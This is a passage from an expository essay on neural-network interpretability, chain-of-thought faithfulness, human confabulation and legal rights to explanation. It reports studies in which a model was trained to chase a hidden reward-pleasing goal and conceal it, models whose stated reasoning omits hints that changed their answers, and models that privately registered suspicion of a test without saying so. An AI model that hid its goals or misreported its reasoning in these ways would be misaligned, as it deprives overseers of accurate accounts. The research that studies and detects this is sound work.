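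Wu and colleagues also compared the accounts with a demanding test. They turned each account into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without trying all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements. A good account lets the program take shortcuts, but wherever the account leaves out a detail, the program has to assume the worst case, which weakens the guarantee. Across 100 networks, trying every pair took 2.2 seconds on average, while the program based on their own account took 0.75 seconds. That program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but guaranteed nothing for about half. The program based on elimination guaranteed nothing for any of them.

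A failed guarantee does not refute an explanation, because the program may have been too conservative. But Wu and colleagues also repeated the Stander team's interventions on a network that could not have worked by elimination, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. The interventions therefore could not distinguish a correct account from an incorrect one.

This dispute is encouraging for people who believe in a single mechanism, because two accounts that seemed to conflict turned out to be parts of a fuller one. Similarly, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that earlier interpretations of how networks do clock addition are versions of one general method. But many of the networks that Wu and colleagues could not give a guarantee for really did depart from their account, even though they had the same design and task.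 A correct explanation of one network may therefore be wrong for a similar one.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for the number that would appear significant by chance.

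*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same idea to networks that have learned nothing. Researchers often look for knowledge in a network by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from the network's activity. The paper trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activity of BERT, an older language model. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer. The paper then trained probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and the probes on the trained model did not do significantly better than those on the random copies at any layer.

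Even a random network turns "wonderful" and "terrible" into different numbers, and the probe can learn which numbers go with which kind of review. The probe shows that the information is in those numbers, but all of it may have come from the words of the review.

Some findings hold up in the comparison. When probes read latitude and longitude from a small model's activity on place names, much of their success came from the model's representations of words before any layer had processed them. But by the last layers, probes did clearly better on the trained model than on the random versions, so its layers had added some information about geography.

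Sparse autoencoders, which supply many of the features that make up circuits, have similar problems. The salmon paper cites researchers who used them to find sensible-looking features in random language models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested them on artificial data whose true features were known, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. These results are a good reason to distrust a feature when its label is the only evidence for it. They are a weaker reason to doubt the Dallas circuit, because researchers also tested it by intervening on the model.

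### Whether finite evidence can ever be enough

The philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025), in *"Interpretability" and "Alignment" Are Fool's Errands*, argues that better tests cannot solve the problem. Researchers can observe only a limited sample of a large language model's outputs and internal activity, and they have to infer from that sample what the model has learned. For any well-behaved function that fits the observations, infinitely many others fit equally well but go wrong under some condition that has not come up yet. For example, a model that has made only fair loan decisions so far could be following a rule that treats applicants fairly until 2030 and then refuses them all. Arvan concludes that nobody can reliably tell which function a model has learned, or reliably align the model with human values.

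Arvan is drawing on an old puzzle from Nelson Goodman. Every green emerald anyone has seen is also "grue", meaning green if first observed before a certain future date and blue otherwise, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". But all science faces this problem. Every measurement of gravity is compatible with a law under which things start falling upwards in 2030, and engineers still rely on the ordinary law when they build bridges. Arvan's conclusion follows only if the strange functions deserve as much belief as the ordinary ones, and fitting the data doesn't show that they do.

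Networks also differ from emeralds because we can sometimes read the rule that produces their behavior. The loan network's three lines fix the score for every income and debt, and the date is not an input, so anyone who reads them can rule out a change of policy in 2030 unless somebody changes the weights. Nobody can yet read a large language model in this way, and such a model can pick up the date from its input. Arvan's argument is therefore a fair warning about untested conditions. But a proof that applies to every possible body of evidence cannot show how serious the danger is, because that depends on the model and the tools.

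He and colleagues work out what a limited number of experiments can establish if researchers accept a small risk of error. Their central result is that

average number of trials ≥ ln(1/α) / D*

Here α is the accepted chance of wrongly asserting a claim, and D* measures how much each trial helps to distinguish the real network from the most similar one for which the claim is false. With α at 5%, a researcher needs on average at least 30 trials if D* is 0.1 and about 3,000 if D* is 0.001. If D* is 0, no number of trials is enough, as with the two loan networks for a clerk who sees only their scores.

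They then tested claims about seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, such as the claim that a group of at most three components carries the answer to a certain kind of question. They established 220 of 223 claims, and about nine in ten took roughly as many trials as they had predicted. This is among the best evidence so far that people can settle questions about a model's mechanism. However, the claims are modest and cover only the kinds of prompt the team used, while Arvan's worry is about the other kinds.

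### Hopes for an MRI scan

In April 2025 Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging much more work on interpretability. He hoped that within five to ten years researchers would have something like an MRI scan for AI, which could reveal a model's faults before anyone relied on it. He also thought interpretability could help scientists learn from models that predict DNA and protein sequences, whose patterns people often find hard to understand.

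A month later, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) published a reply of sorts, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They wrote that years of effort had failed to provide insight into how AI systems behave, and blamed a mistaken assumption underlying the field. Their case is close to Lillicrap and Kording's argument that capable networks have no short description. Hendrycks has helped develop an alternative called representation engineering, which starts from broad patterns of activity across a network rather than from its smallest parts.

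The bracket circuit let researchers predict a mistake they had not yet seen. That counts as insight, so "failed to provide insight" goes too far. But the mistake was in a tiny model, and Amodei's hopes concern large ones. The useful question is whether people with interpretability tools do better at some real task than people without them.

The best-known attempt to find out is an experiment at Anthropic. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a secret goal. The model gave whatever answers it predicted would score well with the automated system that rated it during training, even if that meant putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. They also trained it not to admit this. Four teams who knew nothing about the goal then investigated the model, and three identified the goal. Their methods included sparse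 autoencoders, searches of the training data, and attempts to trick the model into revealing the goal. The team that failed could only send the model messages and read its replies.

This shows that outsiders can uncover a hidden goal if they have enough access. It is weaker evidence about interpretability, because the three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and the fourth had neither. The organisers had also planted a goal that someone could find. A goal that arose by accident might leave no such evidence in the training data.

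### Simple probes against sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a more direct comparison, reported by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues in March 2025. The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including messages unlike those in the training examples. Probes that used the features of a sparse autoencoder did worse than ordinary linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the network's activity and needed little compute. The team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for the time being. In one version of their essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott say that DeepMind gave mechanistic interpretability as a whole a lower priority, which is more than the team announced.

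*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached a similar result with 113 datasets. It tested four difficult conditions: few examples, very unequal categories, wrong labels, and test data of a different kind from the training data. On average, ordinary probes did better than those using sparse autoencoders in all four. Combining the two did not reliably help. The paper notes that earlier successes, such as removing a bias from a classifier, had each come from a single example, and that some had weak comparisons. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers admit that promising results had repeatedly fooled them, and that the advantage disappeared each time they looked harder for a simple method to compare with.

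These are strong results about detection, but a probe can only find what its user already has in mind. To train one, someone must collect examples of harmful and harmless messages. The teams in Anthropic's audit had no examples of the hidden goal because they didn't know what it was. A long list of features might help with a search like that. A probe also can't show what a model does with the information. A hospital could use a probe to learn that its X-ray network encodes which hospital an image came from, but it would need an intervention to find out whether this affects the diagnosis.

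Neel Nanda led the study of the clock network, belonged to the DeepMind team, and supervised the research on the 113 sets of data. In 2025 he argued that interpretability alone was unlikely to become a reliable way to catch a deceptive model, and that developers should use it as one safeguard among several. By the end of that year his team had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks. They preferred to pick a concrete problem, try the simplest method first, and measure whether more elaborate methods did better.

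Nanda's approach does not require each network to have a single correct explanation, an option Méloux and colleagues also mention. If an explanation lets people predict and control what a network does, they may not care that others would work equally well. This is sensible as long as the explanations agree about the cases that matter. But two explanations of the X-ray network could fit every image from two hospitals and disagree about every image from a third.

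### What would settle it

A larger and fairer version of the audit could show whether knowing the mechanism helps. Suppose an independent body prepares 60 models, 30 with a hidden fault. Some of the faults arose by accident in training. Every team gets the same time, money and training data, and may use probes. Half of the teams also get features and circuits for their model. The rest get equally polished features and circuits that actually come from a random network, to control for any advantage from merely feeling well informed. If the first group finds more faults without raising more false alarms, the mechanism helps. If it does no better over several rounds, even as the tools improve, Hendrycks and Hiscott are right about the practical value of this research, whether or not each network has one true mechanism.

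The question of a single mechanism needs a different test. Two teams could analyse the same model separately, then predict the results of interventions that neither has tried, on inputs unlike those they have studied. If their predictions conflict, at least one of the explanations is wrong or incomplete, and the experiment will show where. If both teams predict every result correctly, any difference between their diagrams may matter no more than the order of the loan network's hidden units.

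## Do stated reasons match what produced the answer, in models and in people?

Tracing a circuit can take hours and still leave researchers disagreeing, but anyone can ask a language model why it gave an answer and get a fluent reply in seconds. Many researchers already treat what models write about their reasoning as an explanation. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used such text also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

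Whether a model's stated reasons are right depends on their purpose. They may be meant to give good grounds for the answer or to report truthfully how the model reached it, and they can do one without doing the other.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, it answered 95. They traced the features that contributed to the answer and found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a result near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

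The path for last digits relies on a feature that works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums. The same feature is active in text that contains no plus sign, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Haiku has to predict the year. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, Haiku's prediction changed to 1998.

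They also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. This is the method children learn at school, but it isn't the one the researchers found.

The reply correctly justifies the answer of 95. Anyone who doubts the answer can check each step, and the method works for any two numbers. The reply is a better reason to believe the answer than the process that produced it, which gives the right result only when its rough estimate is within 5 of the true sum.

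The reply is false as a report of what happened, and someone who believed it would look for the wrong mistakes. A person who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85 instead of 95, but she can't make that mistake with 31 + 58, where there is nothing to carry. If Haiku's rough estimate went wrong, the last digit would still be right, but the answer could be ten too high as easily as ten too low. Haiku could answer 105 instead of 95, or 99 instead of 89 for 31 + 58.

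Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do sums in a different way. This example covers only one sum in a small model, but it is valuable because researchers seldom have an independent account of a model's process to compare with the model's own. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues that most studies of whether models report their reasoning truthfully have answered an easier question instead, because nobody knows how a large language model reaches most of its conclusions.

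### Hints that change the answer

Haiku described its method after it had answered. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so this text can help produce the answer, and it is more likely to be a true report than an explanation written afterward.

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons match what produced its answer, even without knowing the whole process, by planting one cause themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

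In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models hints, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or an opinion from a supposed expert. The hints swayed the models' answers, but their written reasoning did not mention them. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. When further training led a model to exploit hints more often, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

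*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test with 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints. Hints changed the answer to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then classified whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. By its classifications, acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

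Young also used a second method of scoring, which first searched the text for telltale words such as "professor" and passed any unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The two methods gave very different results for some hints:

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
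| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gives this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The word search counts any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. A chain of thought that mentioned the opinion, stated an intention to work the problem out independently, and then gave bad arguments for the professor's option would pass the word search but might well fail Claude Sonnet 4's test. The choice of method also changes which model looks best, since Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by the word search and panel but seventh by Claude Sonnet 4's count.

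DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that the difference comes from his more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Whatever the cause, a single percentage is not a fixed property of a model.

Most users read only the final answer. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Young describes this as suppression, though an answer may omit the hint because answers are short. Either way, a loan applicant who received only such an answer would not learn about the hint.

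Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests count incomplete reports as false. A network's computation is spread over a vast number of units, so any account in sentences has to leave things out. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. When they allowed models more computation, mentions of the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings, and they attribute many of the earlier omissions to tight length limits. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Chen's finding that chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

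The objection has some force, but how much an omission matters depends on what is left out. An explanation that doesn't mention that the model recognised the letter B misleads no one. But if a model chose B because a professor did, then wrote a page of chemistry to support it, a reader will think the chemistry determined the answer, even if every sentence of it is true.

### Preferences in the user's files

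An assistant model is more likely to find out what its user would like to hear than to be given a professor's tip. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions that came with evidence of the user's outlook. For example, a question about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees might come with evidence that the user was liberal or conservative. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a search the model had supposedly made.

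Gema and colleagues then counted how often the chain of thought behind answers that matched the user's outlook recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded this less often when they had to infer the outlook from raw material, and less often when the evidence came from a search rather than a message. The gap between messages and searches ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Warning the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

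Some answers may report no tailoring because there was none. Each question had two sides, and between 43% and 58% of the answers matched the user's side, so many may have done so by coincidence. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by using only questions on which the model took no firm position without the evidence. But if search results influence models less, there will be less tailoring to report.

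### When a model needs to write things down

A model can use a hint such as "the answer is B" without writing anything, because the hint takes no working out. To do a task that is too hard for it without written steps, a model has to write those steps somewhere, most likely in its chain of thought.

The most direct test of this idea is METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, a 2025 study by a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR collected mathematics problems with whole-number answers that a model had got wrong in all ten attempts, and supplied a clue with each, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. Some clues took several steps to use, such as a programmer's note that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without writing out their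 reasoning. It found only three in which a model may have neither shown the steps nor mentioned the clue.

However, METR's standard is easier to meet than Chen's. METR illustrates it with a clue that gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2. A model that writes that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, and later adds 7, would pass because it shows the steps, even though it gives a false account of where they came from. When METR checked only whether the models mentioned the clue, the models often left it out, even when it was complicated.

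Even when a model's stated reasoning is false, it can reveal that the model used a clue. METR had another model read the reasoning without seeing the clue, and it detected 99.3% of the cases in which a clue had been used. It also wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest solutions, so most alarms would be false if clue use were rare. If one run in a thousand used a clue, 100,000 runs would produce about 99 correct alarms and 3,800 false ones.

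*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests whether a model's chain of thought affects its answer by altering the text and checking the answer that follows. Models answered easy questions correctly whatever the altered text said, but on hard questions they followed the text even when it was wrong. How hard the question was for the model mattered far more than how the researchers had altered the text. The paper notes that this shows whether the text affects the answer, not whether the text reflects the computation that wrote it.

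In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested when a model settles on its answer. They stopped DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at various points in their reasoning and tried to predict the final answer by probing the model's internal activity, by forcing it to answer at once, and by having a separate model read only the text so far. On general-knowledge questions, the probe and the forced answers usually predicted the final answer from the start, while the text did not reveal it until much later. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began close to guessing, and for DeepSeek-R1 they improved at almost the same rate.

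Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on the easy questions performative. That may be a little harsh, since a person who remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 can still sensibly check it by adding. But a reader who takes the text as a record of how the model reached its answer will be wrong about most of these questions. They also found that the probe could read the final answer earlier in larger models. If that trend continues, more capable models will need written reasoning for fewer tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

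A task can also be too hard for a model even with written steps. Anthropic reports that when Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, researchers found features for the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, its answer described a calculation, but they found no sign that it had done one. That is weak evidence by itself, because their method misses much of what the model does. They found better evidence of made-up reasoning when they gave Haiku a hint about the answer, and it worked backwards to find intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted result. So a chain of thought is most informative when a model can do the task with written steps but not without them.

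### Whether a model can observe itself

Models may sometimes have access to their own activity, even though Haiku gave a false account of its addition. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested for such access by planting a state that the model could then report. To get a pattern for the word "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activity when it was asked about dust and subtracted its average activity for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it noticed anything.

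The model succeeded only if it reported noticing an injected thought before naming the word, so that it could not have inferred the injection from its own reply. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The injected patterns did not make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward yes does not explain the successes. In one failed trial, with the pattern for "ocean" injected, the model denied noticing anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

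A yes from this model is therefore good evidence of an injection. If half of all trials contained an injection, a no would lower the chance of one only from 50% to 44%. Even when the model correctly said yes, it often added details about how the thought felt, which nobody could check.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking for a reason. Lindsey made it look as though Opus 4.1 had replied "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to. The model answered that the word was an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the pattern for bread into the model's activity before that reply, it answered that it had meant to say the word. The model seems to have used its earlier activity, and not just the text of the conversation, to answer. The experiment also shows that tampering with that activity can make the model claim an intention it never had.

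A model's reports about itself also depend on what it has read about models. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which almost always denied that anything had been injected. Yet its middle layers showed clear signs of detecting the injections, and these signs faded in the last layers. After the model was given a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9% of injections instead of 0.3%, while its false-alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model's denial may therefore reflect what it has learned to say about machines.

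### The part of a model's activity that it can put into words

An Anthropic paper from July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asks which internal patterns a model is able to report. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers looked for the pattern that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. A pattern might do this in one particular conversation by chance, so they averaged over a thousand texts. Apart from some rescaling, the calculation is

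word scores = W · J · h

Here h is the model's activity at some layer, and J is the average effect that a small change in h has on the final layer's activity, at that point in the text and afterwards. W is the table the model uses to turn final-layer activity into a score for each word. The high-scoring words are those the model is ready to output if an occasion arises.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "soccer" scored highly. When the researchers swapped the soccer pattern for the rugby pattern, the model reported it had thought of rugby.

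The researchers then split the model's full representation of each concept into the part made of these word patterns and everything else. The word patterns accounted for only 6% or 7% of the representation's activity, measured by variance. Yet swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest at the same strength. The method partly guarantees this, because the researchers chose the patterns for their effect on words, but the size of the difference is still informative. When they removed the patterns altogether, the model still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities, according to Anthropic.

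A model can also use information without having it in a form it can report. Sonnet 4.5 read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When it only had to continue the passage, it supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" was not among the high-scoring words. When it was asked what part of speech came next, "adjective" did appear among them while it was reading the same passage. Haiku's rough estimate of 92 may also be something the model uses but does not have ready to state, though this is a guess, because Haiku's addition was studied separately, on an older model.

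A model's stated reason can be incomplete because the model has no words for what it used, or because it has the words and leaves them out. The second happened in some safety tests, where words such as "fake" scored highly inside the model but it never wrote that it suspected a test.

### People explain themselves in much the same way

In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier ran something very like a hint experiment on people. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. One solution is to attach a weight to a cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and set a cord swinging, as if by accident. Most of those who then found the solution did so within a minute, but fewer than a third of them mentioned the swinging cord, even under persistent questioning. One solver, a psychology professor, instead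 said he had pictured monkeys swinging through trees.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson used Maier's study in a famous 1977 argument. They also described their own experiment, in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They explained their choice by the knit or feel of the fabric, and when the researchers suggested that position might have mattered, nearly all the shoppers denied it.

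Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgements, and instead give whatever reason seems plausible for someone in their situation. People who only read about an experiment tended to give the same reasons as its participants. Lindsey and colleagues describe something similar in Haiku, which explains addition the way people generally do.

A shopper choosing stockings may have preferred the last pair because it was fresh in her mind and really did seem softer. Her reason would then be true but incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava defend language models in the same way.

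That defence fails for an experiment that Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published in 2005. They showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why, but in some trials they secretly swapped it for the other one by sleight of hand. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the wrong face had. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none.

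Opus 4.1 did better than this in its ordinary state, since it said it had not meant to say "bread". But the comparison is unfair to people because "bread" was an absurd reply, whereas both faces were reasonable choices. A fairer test would replace one of the model's sensible answers with another sensible answer.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report what they are attending to if they think aloud while solving a problem, and that they go wrong mainly when asked afterwards for causes they never attended to. Similarly, the steps METR's models wrote down while they worked were far more reliable than Haiku's account of a sum it had already finished.

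### A double standard for machines

Zerilli and three colleagues had already argued in 2019 that networks and people should be judged by the same standard. They said critics often demand more transparency from automated decisions than any person could offer, since the reasons people give may be tidied up or mistaken.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that some situations, particularly in automated transport, do call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. If a driver runs a stop sign and says she was looking at her phone, others know roughly when she might do it again, because they know how distraction works. If a self-driving car misses a stop sign with a few stickers on it, people have no everyday explanation they can use to predict which signs it will miss next, and the same software may be driving thousands of other cars.

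The experiments on people support the complaint that Zerilli and his colleagues make. If a court rejected a machine's explanation merely because stated reasons can differ from the actual causes, it would also have to reject a great deal of human testimony. The experiments show less clearly that a machine's stated reasons are worth as much as a person's. Even if two witnesses are wrong equally often, one's testimony is worth more if she will be available later to answer for it.

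A stated reason can be useful even when it is false, because people tend to act consistently with the reasons they have given. Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant because she dislikes him, but tells him, perhaps sincerely, that she refused because his debts are twice his income. If she then refuses everyone with such debts so that nobody can accuse her of inconsistency, the reason she gave will be true of those later decisions.

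Experiments suggest that people also hold themselves to reasons they have made up. In 2018 Thomas Strandberg and colleagues asked people for their political opinions and secretly changed some of the answers to the opposite view. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. A week later, their opinions had moved towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had been asked to argue for those answers. This effect makes people more predictable, but it can also commit them to a view they never had good grounds for.

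Language models have something faintly similar. On hard questions, a model's answer follows the reasoning it has already written, and in Young's study some models changed their answers because a hint falsely claimed that they had chosen differently in an earlier conversation that never took place. A loan officer could check such a claim against her files or deny it, but a model with no record of its past decisions has nothing to check, so applicants have to hold the bank, rather than the model, to the model's reasons.

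A model's stated reasons are easier to check than a person's. A bank can rerun a model with the applicant's debts halved and see whether the result is still a refusal, and so find out whether the debts cited as the reason were needed for it. Nobody can run this test on the loan officer, because she can't be returned to the state she was in when she decided. This gives some support to Günther and Kasirzadeh, because it is fairer to demand an accurate report from a system when someone can check it.

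## What is a person affected by a decision owed?

Applicants can hold a bank to the reasons for its model's decision only if the bank has to give them reasons. An applicant who asks why she was refused may want to know what caused the refusal, what change would have reversed it, what reasons somebody had for it, or whether it was justified. Philosophers disagree about which of these answers a bank owes her, and current European and US rules do not all entitle her to the same ones.

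### Planning ahead and objecting afterwards

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) starts with Josef K., the hero of Kafka's novel *The Trial*. Police arrest him without telling him the charge, and the state executes him a year later. He doesn't know the rules, so he could not have avoided this by obeying them, and he can't defend himself against a charge he has never heard. Vredenburgh thinks opaque decisions put many people in a milder version of Josef K.'s position. In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a complex, proprietary model for evaluating teachers, and those who lost their jobs because of it could not find anyone to explain why.

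Vredenburgh calls what K. lacks informed self-advocacy, the ability to have some say in the rules, plan one's conduct to meet them, and get mistakes corrected. People need this ability most in institutions they can't avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and, for most people, banks. She argues that explanations protect it better than anything else, that nobody could reasonably reject the burden of providing them, and that this is enough to make explanation a right.

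She thinks people who want to object to a decision need to know the rule and the main normative reasons for it, but usually not the decision-maker's motivating reasons. Kyle Behm, for example, applied for several low-skilled jobs that required a personality test, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants would not have known what to make of "red". They would have needed to hear why the employer thought the test was relevant to the job.

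Knowing the general rule can be enough to expose a mistake. An Australian government program looked for welfare fraud by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half. The program would treat her as having earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she was claiming benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could challenge their debt notices without knowing more about how the program had handled their own cases.

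Vredenburgh argues that people need causal explanations to plan. She mainly means the causes of outcomes such as repaying a loan, rather than the causes of a model's output, because people can sometimes improve a score without improving what it is supposed to measure. Advice based on the causes of repayment is sensible for borrowers in general, but the refused applicant could follow it and be refused again if the bank's network relies on something else. As Vredenburgh recognises, the applicant therefore also needs to know the bank's rule.

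Vredenburgh accepts that an accurate account of a complicated system may be too difficult to use and that a simple one may be wrong. She proposes giving people short descriptions of the rules and free expert help in applying them, much as caseworkers help people claim welfare. She would forbid the use of any system that seriously harms people or withholds something they are entitled to if nobody can explain it well enough for them to follow its rules.

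Vredenburgh assumes that computer scientists can already produce accurate short descriptions cheaply, and this is the weak point in her argument. Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP values were close to useless for working out which way to change an input, and LIME's line gave the refused applicant the wrong targets. Vredenburgh says that false explanations are useless or harmful, so her ban might apply to more systems than she expects.

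### Reasons that a system may not have

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts much of this moral case but doubts that it supports a right to explanation. She says people want explanations so that they can check whether a decision was fair, keep some control over their lives, and judge whether a system harms society. She also thinks we can at least partly explain a decision by naming a factor that made a difference to it.

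Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a mortgage because she has no long history of borrowing. If she only wants to know what to do next, that may be all she needs. To judge whether the refusal was fair, she also has to know why loan history counts. It would be the deciding factor whether a long history shows that someone borrows responsibly or is simply more common among well-off people, but in the second case the bank is making it harder for poorer people to catch up.

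Taylor concludes that people often need reasons, and that asking an automated system for its reasons is like asking a cloud why it rained. She adds that it may be impossible to identify the factors that made a difference in a complex system. If it is possible, she thinks a right to explanation would require companies to reveal far more than anyone asked of bank managers.

The comparison with a cloud is less of a problem if the applicant asks the bank. Taylor replies that companies often keep their reasons secret, but a law can require them to disclose those reasons. The case is harder when nobody at the bank has a reason, because loan history proved useful in training and nobody asked why. Even then, the bank could compare how often equally wealthy people repay with and without a long loan history. If those with a long history repay more often, the bank has some justification for its rule.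 If they don't, loan history was only a proxy for wealth.

Taylor would rather judge systems by their outcomes, for instance whether a lender consistently favours the rich. Outcomes can reveal a pattern that nobody could see in a single refusal. But they don't help someone who was refused because of a typing error, and Taylor admits it is unclear how well this approach would protect individuals' control over their lives. *No right to an explanation* is more sceptical, and argues that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no such right.

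Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023) note in *Lost in Translation* that the law often makes officials give reasons partly because people decide more carefully when they know they will have to defend their decisions. That pressure doesn't affect a model. They think automatically generated explanations do much more to make people trust a system than to improve its decisions or help people challenge them. That is a good reason to place the duty on the bank, whose managers can feel the pressure and change the model.

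### The refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide what such a duty involves in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer the court calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people affected by such decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told CK a score and said it had given certain social and demographic facts about her equal weight. Oddly, the information it gave her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not told her enough, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that it had. CK went to court again, and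 the Vienna court asked the CJEU what the company had to provide.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so she could check whether the company had described its method truthfully.

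The CJEU instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise form that she could understand. Neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The GDPR also gives people the right to contest a fully automated decision, and the CJEU reasoned that they can't properly use that right if they don't understand how the decision came about.

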